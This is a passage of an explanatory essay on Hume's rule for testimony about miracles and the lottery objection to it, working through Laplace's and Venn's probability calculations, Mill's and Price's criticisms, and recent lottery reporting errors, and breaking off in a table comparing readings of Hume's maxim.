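# Why low probability of a specific outcome does not make a claim extraordinary

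## Hume's rule for testimony and the lottery report that seems to break it

Philosophers have long asked how much the improbability of an event should count against someone who reports it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the best-known answer in his 1748 essay *Of Miracles*. Reports of lottery results are the best-known difficulty for his answer.

*Hume, Miracles and Lotteries* examines the philosopher Hambourger's argument that a lottery example shows Hume's way of judging testimony must be wrong. In the example, a lottery has a million entrants with equal chances of winning, and the *New York Times*, which gets one report in 10,000 wrong, reports that Smith won. Before the draw, Smith's chance of winning was one in a million, so a mistake by the newspaper was a hundred times as likely as a win for Smith. Yet readers believe the report, and they seem right to. Critics had raised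 objections of this kind since the eighteenth century.

### From experience to the maxim

Hume's target was religion, and he hoped to have found "an everlasting check to all kinds of superstitious delusion". But the first half of his essay covers testimony for unusual events of any sort, and its argument has four steps.

1. Experience is our only guide to matters of fact, and a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". A hundred observations on one side and fifty on the other leave the matter doubtful. A hundred against one give fairly strong assurance.
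2. Testimony gets no exemption. We trust witnesses because we have found that their reports usually match the facts, and for no deeper reason. Our trust should therefore vary with what experience teaches about witnesses: how many there are, what character they have, whether they stand to gain, whether they hesitate or protest too much.
3. The event matters too. When a witness reports something we have seldom observed, the experience that speaks for the witness meets other experience that speaks against the story, and each cancels some of the other's force. The more unusual the event, the more the testimony loses. The Romans had a proverb for this: they would not believe such a story if Cato himself told it.
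4. In the extreme case our experience against the event is completely uniform. Hume's word for the support that uniform experience gives is "proof". Even perfect-looking testimony then faces a proof on the other side, and the stronger of the two must win.

Hume draws from this the maxim that "no testimony is sufficient to establish a miracle" unless it is "of such a kind, that its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event it reports. For example, if someone tells him that a dead man was restored to life, he asks whether it is more probable that this person is deceiving him or has been fooled, or that the event happened. He then rejects "the greater miracle".

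Following that procedure requires rating the witness and the event separately and then comparing the ratings. Peter Millican, in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (2024), reads Hume's phrase about testimony "considered apart and in itself" as assuming that each kind of testimony has its own typical probability of being true, whatever it reports. Hambourger's reconstruction, the "principle of relative likelihood", has the same structure. Under it, one should believe a report only if the chance that the event occurred is larger than the chance that the informants are lying or mistaken. For Smith and the newspaper, the first is one in a million and the second is one in 10,000, so by this principle the reader should not believe the paper.

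John Earman proposes a reading of the maxim that avoids this problem in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), a hostile study of the essay by a philosopher of science. He takes both probabilities in the maxim to be the ones we hold after hearing the testimony. The maxim then means that testimony makes a miracle credible only if it makes the miracle more probable than not, which is indisputable but not very informative. The lottery is a problem for the maxim only if the maxim is meant as a method that a person could apply before knowing whether the testimony is credible.

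### The marvellous and the miraculous

Hume distinguished miracles from events that are only extraordinary or marvellous. His example of the second kind is an Indian prince who had never met with frost and refused to believe the first accounts of it. Hume thinks the prince "reasoned justly" and needed very strong testimony to change his mind. But ice was not a miracle for him, because he had never seen water in a cold climate. Frozen water did not conform to his experience, but it did not contradict it either. Similarly, the people of Sumatra have always seen their own rivers flow, but they have never seen a river in Muscovy in winter, so they cannot be certain what one would do.

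A miracle, by contrast, is "a violation of the laws of nature", and it goes against uniform experience of cases where the circumstances are the same. It is rare for a man who seems healthy to drop dead suddenly, but it is not a miracle, because people have seen it happen. A dead man coming back to life would be a miracle, because nobody has observed that "in any age or country". A miracle need not be spectacular. Hume remarks in a footnote that a feather rising when the wind is a little too weak to lift it would be as real a miracle as a house rising into the air. He adds in the same footnote that a miracle, strictly defined, requires an act of God or of some invisible agent.

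Smith's win seems to be an ordinary event. It violates no law of nature, and it is unlike the prince's first news of ice because every draw of this lottery produces a winner. But Hume's third step discounts testimony in proportion to how unusual the event is, even when the event is far from miraculous. If "unusual" means "unlikely beforehand", a win for Smith in particular is more unusual than most things anyone would call a marvel.

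### A slogan with an undefined word in it

The same idea now circulates mostly as a slogan, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". The astronomer Carl Sagan made it famous, chiefly through his book *Broca's Brain* (1979). The earliest use by Sagan cited in *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, a discussion on a linguists' mailing list, is from the *Washington Post* of 16 December 1977. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi had written "extraordinary proof" in a letter of 1975, and later said he had adapted the phrase from Hume. Long before both, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902) that "the more extraordinary the event, the greater the need" for strong proofs. Garson O'Toole (2021), in *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, traces a version of the wording to Benjamin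 Bayly in 1708.

Sceptics are not the only people who have used the slogan. Daniel Loxton, in Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012), found nineteenth-century Christian writers using it against Quakers and Spiritualists. He also found it, almost word for word, in a 1911 book in favour of spirit photography, whose author quoted the principle and then offered what he took to be the extraordinary evidence. Because both sides can accept the rule, it does little to settle such disputes.

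David Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, points out that Sagan never defined "extraordinary" in the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Truzzi later defined it as "unexpected", but Deming notes that this leaves the meaning unsettled, because what people expect depends on their background. He objects that critics can then apply the label to anything outside the mainstream, and cites geologists who used it against the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid struck North America 12,900 years ago. Whether or not that hypothesis is right, objects from space have hit Earth before.

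Truzzi's illustration suggests that he meant something more definite than surprise. In the 1975 letter, which Loxton reprints in part, one witness reports seeing two men shaking hands last Saturday and another reports seeing two men floating in the air. The second report needs more proof because accepting it would force us to rebuild our view of nature, which makes it close to Hume's miracle and very different from a lottery win.

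Laplace defined "extraordinary" just before the sentence from which the slogan derives. He wrote that we sort possible events into classes and regard a class as extraordinary if it contains very few of the possibilities. A hundred heads in a row is extraordinary because very few of the possible sequences are that regular. He added that drawing one particular number out of a million seems to us "an ordinary event" because we have no reason to set that number apart from the rest. Laplace therefore explicitly exempted a case much like Smith's, but the slogan omits this exemption.

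### How evidence changes a probability

Probability theory can state how much evidence a claim needs without using the word "extraordinary" at all. It takes three terms.

The *prior probability* of a claim is how likely the claim is before one takes the evidence in question into account. It still reflects all of one's *background knowledge*, the well-supported generalisations and facts one holds before hearing the claim. The *posterior probability* is how likely the claim is after one takes the new evidence into account. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is equally probable either way, so it does not help one judge the claim. A ratio of 50 means that the evidence is fifty times as probable if the claim is true as it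 is if the claim is false.

Bayes' theorem connects the three. It bears the name of Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay on probability appeared after his death, in 1763, although, as Earman notes, the formula itself is the work of later writers. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of one in five is odds of 1 to 4. Write H for the claim, E for the evidence, and P(E | H) for the probability of E if H is true. Then:

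P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. To derive this, start with the probability that H and E are both true, which is P(H) × P(E | H). Dividing it by P(E) gives P(H | E), and the same steps for not-H give P(not-H | E). Dividing the first result by the second cancels P(E).

A medical test illustrates the theorem. Millican imagines a genetic condition that affects one person in a million, and a yes/no test that is right 99.9 percent of the time, whether or not the person has the condition. How worried should someone who tests positive be?

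The prior odds are 1 to 999,999. A positive result has probability 0.999 if the person has the condition and 0.001 if not, so the likelihood ratio is 999. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 1 to 1,001, or a probability of one in 1,002. The positive result makes the condition about a thousand times more probable, but the condition is still very unlikely. Counting people gives the same answer. Among a billion people, a thousand have the condition and 999 of them test positive. The test also wrongly flags 999,999 of the other 999,999,000, so only one positive in 1,002 is correct.

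Most people find this surprising because they look at the test's accuracy and forget how rare the condition is. Psychologists call this mistake the base rate fallacy, and Millican credits Hume with having in effect identified it. Hume's maxim gives the right threshold in this example. The test is wrong one time in a thousand, and a positive result makes the condition more probable than not exactly when the prior probability is above one in a thousand.

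The example also suggests what "extraordinary evidence" might amount to. Suppose the patient takes the test again, and suppose that its errors are independent, so that a mistake the first time does not make a mistake the second time any more likely. Another positive multiplies the odds by 999 again and brings them to almost exactly even. A third makes them about 997 to 1. Three routine tests have overcome a prior probability of one in a million, and none of the three was remarkable. This fits Deming's view that extraordinary evidence is not a special type of evidence, only a great deal of the usual type. (The independence matters a lot. If the laboratory has mixed up two blood samples, testing the wrong sample three times will not help.)

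No amount of evidence can shift a prior probability of zero, because the prior odds are then also zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero. Earman uses this point against Hume. If uniform experience made a law of nature certain, no observation could count against the law, and looking for exceptions would be pointless. Yet physicists have never seen a proton decay, and they still spend money on experiments to find out whether protons do. Hume himself talks of weighing one proof against another, which makes sense only if a "proof" falls a little short of certainty. Earman therefore concludes that marvels and miracles differ only in degree. Both have low priors, and miracles have the lower ones.

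That puts Smith's win on the same scale as the marvels and the miracles. Under Bayes' theorem, evidence for any claim with a prior of one in a million must have a likelihood ratio of about a million to make the claim more probable than not. The newspaper report does not seem to be nearly that strong. If we treat the newspaper like the genetic test, as a source that is wrong one time in 10,000, its likelihood ratio is 9,999. The posterior probability that Smith won is then about 1 percent, and a sensible reader should assume a misprint.

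No sensible reader disbelieves the lottery report. The calculation goes wrong in the likelihood ratio, which uses the newspaper's overall error rate instead of the chance that it would wrongly name Smith. The theorem and the prior are both sound. But this correction doesn't settle how to treat other improbable stories. If the same newspaper, with the same record, reported that two men floated over Fifth Avenue, most readers would want much more evidence than its word. Low prior probability cannot by itself explain the difference, since Smith's win was also improbable. We still need to identify which property of a claim makes it require more evidence than an ordinary, fairly reliable report can supply.

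## How a fallible report makes a winning number credible

The newspaper gets one report in 10,000 wrong, but hardly any of its wrong reports would name Smith. In the chapter on testimony in his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace showed how to calculate the chance of a false report that makes a particular claim. He gave two examples with the same witness and the same odds against the event, and got very different answers.

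### Laplace's tickets and balls

In the first example, an urn holds a thousand numbers. Someone draws one, and a witness reports that it was 79. Experience has shown that one in ten of this witness's reports is false. How likely is it that 79 was drawn?

Laplace compares the two ways in which the announcement could have come about.

1. Number 79 came up and the witness truthfully said so. The chance of 79 is 1/1,000 and the chance of a true statement is 9/10, so the chance of both is 9/10,000.
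2. Another number came up and the witness falsely said 79. The chance that another number came up is 999/1,000, and the chance of a false statement is 1/10. But a false statement could name any of the 999 numbers that did not come up. If the witness has no reason to prefer one of them, the chance of hitting on 79 is 1/999. Multiplying the three figures gives 1/10,000.

The second result is the *false-report probability*, the chance that the witness would make this exact report although it is untrue. It is a thousand times smaller than the witness's general error rate of 1/10. The true announcement is nine times as probable as the false one, so the probability that 79 came up is 9/10. This equals the witness's usual reliability, so the long odds against 79 have not made the report less credible.

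In the second example, the urn holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and the same witness announces that the ball drawn was white. The chance that the ball is white and the witness reports it truthfully is still 1/1,000 times 9/10. The chance that the ball is black and the witness falsely reports white is 999/1,000 times 1/10. This calculation has no third factor, unlike the one in the first example, because the only false report the witness can give of a black ball is that it was white.

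| | "It was number 79" | "It was white" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |
| Chance of a true report | 9/10,000 | 9/10,000 |
| False-report probability | 1/10,000 | 999/10,000 |
| Posterior probability | 9/10 | 9/1,008 |

The report of a white ball is therefore less than 1 percent likely to be true. The two events were equally improbable and the witness was equally truthful, so the difference comes entirely from how likely each false report was. With a million numbers, the report "79" still has a 9/10 probability of being true, but with a million balls, one of them white, the probability that the ball was white falls to 9 in 1,000,008.

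We can now correct the calculation about Smith. For the newspaper to name Smith wrongly, someone else must win, and the paper must make a mistake and name Smith out of the 999,999 people who did not win. If it is equally likely to name any of them, the chance of this false report is one in 10 billion. The chance that Smith wins and the paper reports it correctly is 9,999 in 10 billion. So, given the report, the odds are 9,999 to 1 that Smith won, and readers are right to believe the paper.

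### Counting the announcements

The English logician John Venn reached the same results by counting what the witness would say over a long run of drawings. In 10,000 drawings from the bag with one white ball, white comes up about 10 times, and the witness reports it correctly 9 times. Black comes up 9,990 times, and the witness wrongly says "white" on 999 of them. We therefore hear "white" 1,008 times, and only 9 of those reports are true.

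Now suppose that the balls carry the numbers 1 to 1,000. Number 25 comes up 10 times, and the witness names it correctly 9 times. On the other 9,990 drawings the witness still makes 999 mistakes, but they are spread over 999 wrong numbers, so only one of them is a false "25". Nine of the ten announcements of "25" are therefore true.

The witness makes a thousand mistakes in each run. With the colours, nearly all of them are false reports of "white", while with the numbers, no single number is wrongly announced more than a few times. Millican's genetic test is like the colours case because it has only two possible results and nearly all its mistakes are false positives. This is why comparing the prior probability directly with the error rate makes sense for the test but fails for Smith.

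Venn also pointed out that a figure such as "right nine times in ten" depends on the difficulty of the question as well as the quality of the witness. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time may be guessing. If a guesser says that we have won a lottery with a thousand tickets and one prize, our chance of having won is still one in a thousand. But someone who is right half the time about which of a thousand balls was drawn must have looked with some care, because a guesser would be right only once in a thousand times. Similarly, in Laplace's chapter, when a witness who is right four times in ten announces a number, that number becomes less probable if the urn holds two numbers and more probable if it holds three.

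It is often unclear which question a witness is answering. In Venn's example, a man says that he has drawn the seven of spades, and we may not know whether he was asked "Which card did you draw?" or "Did you draw the seven of spades?" Venn advised judging from the circumstances how many different things the witness might have said. A person who settles a point already in dispute has in effect said yes or no, while a person who tells an original story, or goes into detail, could have said many other things.

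Venn also gave an everyday case that resembles the white ball. He would believe his gardener, whom he trusted in ordinary matters, if the man told him that the dog had run away, but he would hesitate if the man said that the dog had gone mad. The gardener is no worse a witness when the dog really is mad. But other complaints, such as fits, are much more common than madness, and most reports of mad dogs are mistaken reports of those complaints.

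### The detail ratio

Both of Laplace's examples follow from one general formula. The derivation was written for this report, not taken from Laplace or Venn, but every step is standard.

Start by splitting the claim into its *kind* and its *detail*. The kind is the general sort of event that the claim asserts, for example that a lottery produced a winning number. The detail is what the claim adds, for example that the number was 79. Then define five quantities:

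- k is the probability that an event of this kind happened.
- t is the probability that the witness reports it correctly if it did. Assume that this is the same whatever the detail.
- d is the share of true events of this kind that have the stated detail.
- f is the probability that the witness makes a false report of this kind, either because no such event happened or because it happened with a different detail.
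- e is the share of those false reports that state this detail.

For a true report, the event must happen, it must have the stated detail, and the witness must get it right. The probability of all this is k × d × t. For a false report with the same content, the witness must make a false report of this kind and it must state this detail, which has probability f × e. The posterior odds are the first of these divided by the second:

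posterior odds = (k × d × t) / (f × e) = (k × t / f) × (d / e)

The first factor, k × t / f, gives the odds that a report of this kind from this witness is true, before we look at the detail. It depends on how common such events are and how often the witness is wrong. The second factor, d / e, is the *detail ratio*, which is how often events of this kind have the stated detail, divided by how often false reports of this kind state it.

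In Laplace's first example a drawing certainly took place, so k is 1. The witness is right nine times in ten, so t is 9/10, f is 1/10, and the first factor is 9. If the urn holds N tickets, each comes up in 1/N of the drawings, so d is 1/N. Among the false reports, the ticket drawn was not 79 in a share (N − 1)/N of cases, and the witness then picks 79 from the N − 1 wrong numbers with probability 1/(N − 1). Multiplying these gives e, which is also 1/N. The detail ratio is therefore 1, and the posterior odds stay at 9 to 1 whether the urn holds ten tickets or ten billion. A more specific report describes a less likely event, but a mistaken witness is also less likely, by the same factor, to give exactly that report.

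For the white ball, the first factor is still 9 and d is still 1/1,000. But 999 of every 1,000 false reports are of a white ball, so e is 999/1,000 and the detail ratio is 1/999. The posterior odds are 9 to 999, which matches Laplace's probability of 9/1,008.

A detail ratio of 1 does not guarantee that a report is credible, because the first factor can still be low. Powerball, an American lottery, holds drawings on Mondays, Wednesdays and Saturdays. Suppose a website lists winning numbers for a Tuesday. A Tuesday drawing is very unlikely to have taken place, so k is small and a reader should suspect a mistake in the date. The reader should be just as suspicious if the website reported a Tuesday drawing without giving any numbers, so the particular numbers are not the reason for doubt.

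### Mill's objection to Laplace

John Stuart Mill, in *Of The Grounds Of Disbelief*, a chapter of his textbook *A System of Logic*, accepted Laplace's conclusion about the tickets but rejected the one about the balls. He first objected that Laplace gave the witness the same error rate in both examples. A person with only one mistake to avoid is much less likely to make one than a person with 999 to avoid. Mill said that a messenger who gets a lottery number wrong one time in ten might not get a colour wrong once in a thousand.

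This objection is sound. If the messenger is wrong about colours exactly once in a thousand times, the chance of a true report of white is 1/1,000 times 999/1,000, and the chance of a false one is 999/1,000 times 1/1,000. These are equal, so the report is 50 percent likely to be true, compared with Laplace's figure of under 1 percent. The pattern Laplace noticed still holds, because a messenger who is right about colours 999 times in a thousand is right only half the time when the announcement is "white".

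Mill's second complaint is that Laplace made the black balls artificially alike. Suppose that the balls are numbered, that the white one is number 79, and that a mistaken witness misremembers the number and gives the colour that goes with it. Such a witness will falsely say "white" only after mistaking another number for 79, which happens as rarely as it did with the tickets. The report "white" is then 9/10 credible after all.

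His best-known example is a regiment of 999 Englishmen and one Frenchman. One man has died in action, and a witness says it was the Frenchman. Beforehand, this was exactly as improbable as the white ball. Yet we would believe it as readily as if the witness had named John Thompson, one of the Englishmen, because the Englishmen are all different people and a mistaken or lying witness could have named any of them. In the formula, the Frenchman accounts for one death in a thousand and, if nothing singles him out for error, one false report in a thousand, so the detail ratio is 1. His being the only Frenchman matters only if it affects how people make mistakes about him.

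Mill also asks us to imagine holding ticket 79 in a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one prize. We ask the witness whether the winning number was 79 or some other, instead of asking which number won. Mill thinks it absurd that the answer "79" should be far less credible just because we changed the question. Whether Mill is right depends on how the witness makes mistakes. A witness who saw the ticket and occasionally misreads a digit will seldom say "79" falsely, however we phrase the question. A witness who gives the wrong one of the two answers a tenth of the time, whatever number won, will say "79" falsely 111 times for every time it is true. Venn took much the same view of Laplace's example. He thought that such a case hardly ever occurs in life, but that the conclusion follows if one does.

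So Mill is right to criticize Laplace for using the same error rate for different questions, but Laplace's arithmetic is still correct. Mill advises us to estimate in each case how probable it is that the witness would have given this testimony if the fact were not true. He offers this as a correction to Laplace, but Laplace's second step calculates the same thing once we replace the assumed error rate with a realistic one. Mill goes too far when he adds that Laplace's doctrine is "wholly inapplicable" to most coincidences, since that depends on which false reports the witness's mistakes actually produce.

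### The sum for a real lottery

A Powerball player chooses five white numbers from 69 and one red number from 26. There are 11,238,513 ways to choose the white numbers, and multiplying by 26 gives 292,201,338 possible combinations. The North Dakota Lottery gives the odds of winning the jackpot as 1 in 292,201,338.

*One winner claims 9th largest Powerball jackpot in game history* (Salina Post, 2026) reports that the numbers drawn on 4 November 2026 were 15, 34, 41, 53, 56 and red 21. It is a local news item based on a release from the Multi-State Lottery Association. One ticket, sold in New Jersey, matched all six numbers and won $847 million. How much should a reader trust the six numbers?

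To do the sum we need an error rate, and a mistake in Iowa provides a rough one. The Iowa Lottery posted the wrong Powerball numbers after the drawing of 27 November 2023. Its spokesperson told Hanson (2023), in *Error leads to wrong numbers reported in Iowa for Monday Powerball drawing*, that staff had last entered incorrect numbers in 2016. At the current three drawings a week, seven years contain about 1,100 drawings, so one error in a thousand is a reasonable guess. (If the spokesperson was counting mistakes in all of the lottery's games, the rate per drawing is lower.)

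If one report in 1,000 is wrong, and a mistake is equally likely to produce any incorrect line, the chance that these six numbers come up and the report gives them correctly is 1/292,201,338 times 999/1,000. The chance that other numbers come up and the report gives these six by mistake is 1/292,201,338 times 1/1,000. The factor 1/292,201,338 appears in both, so it cancels, and the odds are 999 to 1 that the report is correct.

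The report's likelihood ratio is about 292 billion, so by the measure in Bayes' theorem, a few lines on a local news site are extraordinarily strong evidence. This is easy to miss because the strength comes from the 292 million wrong combinations the site could have printed but did not. If we had treated the site as a yes-or-no witness, its likelihood ratio would have been only 999, and we would have concluded that the odds against these numbers were still about 292,000 to 1.

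A CNN story, *Winning ticket drawn in New Jersey for $847 million Powerball jackpot* (Boyette and Aguilar Prieto, 2026), gave the same six numbers. Agreement between witnesses can be strong evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Venn calculated that if two independent witnesses, each right nine times in ten, both name the same ball out of a thousand, the odds that they are right are 80,919 to 1. To be wrong, they would both have to make a mistake and happen to choose the same wrong number. If two such witnesses both say "white", the probability that they are right is only 7.5 percent. Venn's figure for the numbered balls requires independence, but both news stories relied on the lottery's own announcement. The second story therefore protects readers against a misprint in the first, but not against a mistake in the announcement.

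### How lotteries get their numbers wrong

The Powerball calculation assumed that a mistake is equally likely to produce any incorrect line of numbers. Mistakes do happen, and Powerball warns on its website that the official drawing results prevail if there is a discrepancy. Several recorded cases can be used to check the assumption.

The Iowa error mainly shows that two checks may not be independent. As a safeguard, the lottery has staff in two places enter the numbers, and both entered incorrect ones. In a statement quoted in Entrepreneur's *State Accidentally Posts the Wrong Powerball Winning Numbers*, the lottery said that its "redundant reporting procedures failed". If the two entries matched, as such a check would normally require, a shared cause is much more probable than two unrelated slips, which would very rarely produce the same wrong line out of 292 million. Shared causes make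 the error rate higher than two separate checks would suggest, which lowers the first factor in the formula, but they do not by themselves make one line of numbers more doubtful than another.

In May 2022 the host of a televised drawing for another lottery, Mega Millions, read out a 9 as a 6, and the New York Lottery published the wrong number. The other five numbers were right, according to Newsday's *'Human error' causes NY Lottery to give wrong Mega Millions number*. Laplace's witness, when wrong, chooses at random from all the wrong numbers, but a person who misreads a ball reports something close to the truth. For most purposes this makes no difference, because the detail ratio depends on how often false reports name a given number over many drawings, not on how they scatter after any one drawing. If people misread 9 as 6 about as often as they misread 6 as 9, and if other numbers get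 confused about equally often, false reports still name each number about equally often. If 6 and 9 get confused much more often than other numbers, reports of either deserve slightly less trust.

A reporting error can favour one number, as one did in Minnesota. On a Saturday in January 2010, the state's Daily Three game produced 473, but the telephone hotline announced 000 for about three hours. *Lottery "winners" jilted by computer error* (Star Tribune, 2010) reports that the automatic upload failed and an employee using an unfamiliar backup system pressed "process" before typing in the numbers, so the system filled in zeros. The lottery's director of operations said the last similar error had occurred five or six years earlier, when the website briefly showed a wrong combination.

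We can estimate how much this matters. Five or six years of daily drawings is about 2,000, so take the odds that an announcement is correct as 2,000 to 1. Of the two errors the director mentioned, one had a cause that always produces 000. Suppose, then, that half of all errors come out as 000. True drawings produce 000 one time in a thousand, so its detail ratio is 1/1,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/500. The posterior odds for an announcement of 000 are therefore only 4 to 1. For a number such as 473, which gets only a small share of the remaining errors, the odds are about 4,000 to 1. The machine is exactly as likely to draw 000 as 473, and the hotline is the same hotline. (Two errors are far too few to fix the proportion, but any sizeable share of errors at 000 gives a similar result.)

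Newspapers can also print an old result by mistake. Adweek's *Mega Heartbreak* describes how the *Fresno Bee* once printed the previous Friday's Mega Millions numbers in place of Tuesday's, and a reader named Elida Betancourt thought she had won $54 million. Readers had no special reason to doubt the printed numbers unless they remembered Friday's, in which case they had an excellent one. Suppose that a newspaper misprints one result in a thousand, and that one misprint in four repeats the previous result. If it prints Powerball numbers identical to the last ones, the odds are more than 70,000 to 1 that it has repeated the old result by mistake. The detail ratio therefore depends partly on what the person hearing the report already knows.

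People who find their own numbers in the newspaper usually have no more reason to doubt the report than other readers do, even though a win for them is so improbable. Newspapers do make mistakes. Jim Sprague of Colorado believed for an hour that he and his wife had won $4.3 million because, as Westword reported, the *Pueblo Chieftain* had misprinted the numbers. But a misprinted line is no more likely than a correct one to match a given ticket, provided that the mistake has nothing to do with the ticket. Calling the lottery is still an easy way to check.

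A recent mistake in Belgium was closer to Laplace's white ball. After the EuroMillions drawing of 24 November 2026, the national lottery emailed players results that listed 356,906 winners of the €46 million jackpot. Le Figaro's *«Il y a eu un malentendu»* (2026) reported that there were none. The lottery blamed a misunderstanding about how the prizes were distributed. The kind of claim here is a count of jackpot winners, and the detail is 356,906. Federalna's *Lutrija greškom obavijestila hiljade Belgijanaca da su osvojili milione eura* (2026) gives the chance of matching all the numbers as about one in 139 million. At those odds, so many winners would require roughly 50 trillion tickets, unless many players had chosen the same numbers. True counts are almost never that large, but a mix-up in a table of prizes can easily produce such a figure, so the detail ratio is close to zero.

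The lottery's staff noticed the mistake from the count soon after they sent the message, according to Inquisitr's *Belgian lottery listed 356,906 EuroMillions jackpot winners in error* (2026). A wrong line of winning numbers would have looked like any other line, and Iowa's wrong line stayed up for nearly seven hours.

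## Whether lottery reports refute Hume

Readers are right to believe the newspaper that names Smith as the lottery winner. Hume's critics say his maxim implies that readers should disbelieve the report. Whether the critics are right depends mostly on what Hume meant by the falsehood of testimony.

### Ordinary facts with enormous odds against them

The basic idea is older than Hume's essay. In *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), Joseph Butler, later Bishop of Durham, observed that before we have any proof there is a strong presumption against even the most ordinary facts, and that almost any proof overcomes it. He put the presumption against the story of Caesar at millions to one. If the events of Caesar's life simply came into someone's head, with no evidence for them, that person should assume they were false. Yet we readily believe them when historians report them. (Mill later accused Butler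 of confusing two kinds of improbability.)

George Campbell, the principal of Marischal College in Aberdeen, used the idea against Hume in *A Dissertation on Miracles* (1762). He imagines living for years near a ferry that has crossed the river and returned safely a thousand times. A stranger then tells him, seriously, that the boat has sunk and that he watched from the bank as the current carried the passengers away. Campbell thinks anyone with common sense would take the stranger's report as good evidence that the boat is lost. But if we follow Hume's method, we must weigh two thousand safe crossings against the word of one stranger whose honesty we know nothing about.

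Campbell is right about the ferry, but the case differs from a lottery. Either the boat sank or it didn't, so the stranger had no long list of wrong answers to choose from. He is credible because he could have said nothing. A medical test has to give a result for every patient, but a stranger who lies in one conversation out of ten invents a sinking much less often than that. Suppose that the ferry sinks on one crossing in 2,000, that strangers always report it when it does, and that they falsely report a sinking after one crossing in 100,000. Then about 50 such reports are true for every one that is false. Campbell also said that he would dismiss the story if people who knew the stranger called him a notorious liar who enjoyed alarming people, because such a man makes false reports of exactly this sort.

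Richard Price, the minister who sent Bayes's essay to the Royal Society after Bayes's death, gave the fullest early version of the objection in his *Four Dissertations* (1767). He understood Hume to mean that we should reject a report whenever the event was less probable beforehand than the testimony being false, and he offered several counterexamples.

One of Price's examples is a newspaper that reports the truth two times in three. It prints nine uncommon facts, such as someone reaching the age of a hundred, lightning killing a man, or a woman having triplets. Each of these is rarer than a mistake in such a newspaper, so Hume's principle seems to require us to reject all nine, although by assumption about six are true. Price's conclusion is correct, but only because he has assumed it. His figure of two in three is the share of reports of uncommon facts that are true, and if we know that,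 we already know how likely each report is to be true. Price admitted that his claim was so obviously true that it was trifling. The example does show that once we know a newspaper's record with rare events, the rarity of an event gives no extra reason to doubt the report.

In another example, a witness who is wrong as often as right reports that a particular face of a die came up twice in two throws. The odds against this were 35 to 1, and Price says that the report turns them into an even chance. Two throws have 36 possible outcomes. If the witness was reporting which of the 36 occurred, and mistakes are spread evenly over the 35 wrong outcomes, Price is right. If the witness was only answering yes or no when asked whether that face had come up twice, the answer gives us no information, and the odds are still 35 to 1 against.

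In Price's lottery, someone reports the order in which all 50,000 tickets were drawn. The number of possible orders has 213,237 digits, so any particular order is extremely improbable. Yet even ordinary testimony leaves us in no doubt that the reported order is correct.

Price concluded from such cases that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth". He accepted that a marvellous story can make us suspect a lie, because marvels tempt people to deceive. But he thought that if a witness has no motive to lie and is mistaken one time in ten, any event the witness reports is nine-tenths probable, however unlikely it was beforehand.

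### Hambourger's version

The modern version comes from Hambourger's *Belief in Miracles and Hume's Essay* (1980), which argues that Hume's conclusion rests on two false principles. One is a general principle about when to accept testimony. The other is that we can properly believe that an event is a miracle only if it violates principles as well established as any that experience can support. The example of Smith and the *New York Times* attacks the general principle. The attack needs three premises: Smith's win was improbable beforehand, a reader should still believe the report, and Hume's principle compares the one-in-a-million chance of the win with the newspaper's general error rate, which the example sets at one in 10,000. If all three are true, Hume's principle gives the wrong answer and must be false. Dorothy Coleman replied in *Hume, Miracles and Lotteries* (1988). She says that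 the philosopher Roy Sorensen also used lotteries as counterexamples to Hume, that an answer to Hambourger also answers Sorensen, and that both share an assumption with Butler.

Hume could hardly deny that the reader should believe the report. Such reports are seldom wrong, and we can check this because winners come forward and newspapers print corrections. A defender of Hume can therefore dispute only whether Smith's win was improbable in the sense Hume had in mind and whether Hume would compare those two numbers.

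### Was Smith's win improbable in Hume's sense?

Coleman reads Hume as holding that an event is probable to the degree that it conforms to the known laws of nature. By that measure, Smith is as likely to win the lottery as anyone else, so a reader has nothing to weigh against the newspaper's report. Earman notes that many defenders of Hume reply similarly by distinguishing marvels from miracles. They argue that winning a lottery isn't a miracle, and Hume's maxim mentions only miracles.

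This reply protects the wording of the maxim, but not the argument that leads up to it, which already discounts testimony for events that are merely unusual. In *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, Millican says that Hume treats a miracle as an extreme case of an improbable event and applies the same general principles to both. If the principles fail for lotteries, Hume can't rely on them for miracles. He could still say that miracles face a special hurdle, but Millican thinks that doing so without an argument would beg the question.

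Asking whether an event breaks a law of nature is also too coarse a measure for everyday use. A rare disease breaks none, but its rarity is still a good reason to hesitate before trusting a single positive test.

In later work Coleman defended Hume more radically, arguing that his idea of evidential probability has a different structure from the mathematical one, so writing fractions into his maxim misrepresents it. Her argument has some force, because Hume wrote the essay before anyone had published Bayes's theorem. But Hume did recommend arithmetic. Millican points to the passage on opposing experiences, where Hume tells us to calculate to find "the exact force of the superior evidence".

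We also can't say which of two improbabilities is greater unless we can measure them on a common scale. Campbell had already made this complaint. He compared Hume's method to that of a beginner in arithmetic who is asked whether seven pounds or eleven pence is the larger sum and answers "eleven pence" because eleven is more than seven. If the improbabilities in the maxim are not numbers on one scale, Hume needs to explain how to compare them.

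### What "its falsehood" could mean

The most disputed premise is the one about what Hume would compare. His maxim is a test of whether the testimony is such that "its falsehood" would be "more miraculous" than the event. Commentators have taken "its falsehood" to refer to at least three different probabilities, which give very different results for Smith.

| Meaning of "its falsehood" | Chance that it is false | Chance that Smith won | Result |
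|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony of this kind is false | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 (before the report) | Reader should disbelieve |
| The paper names Smith and is wrong | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 (before the report) | Reader may believe |
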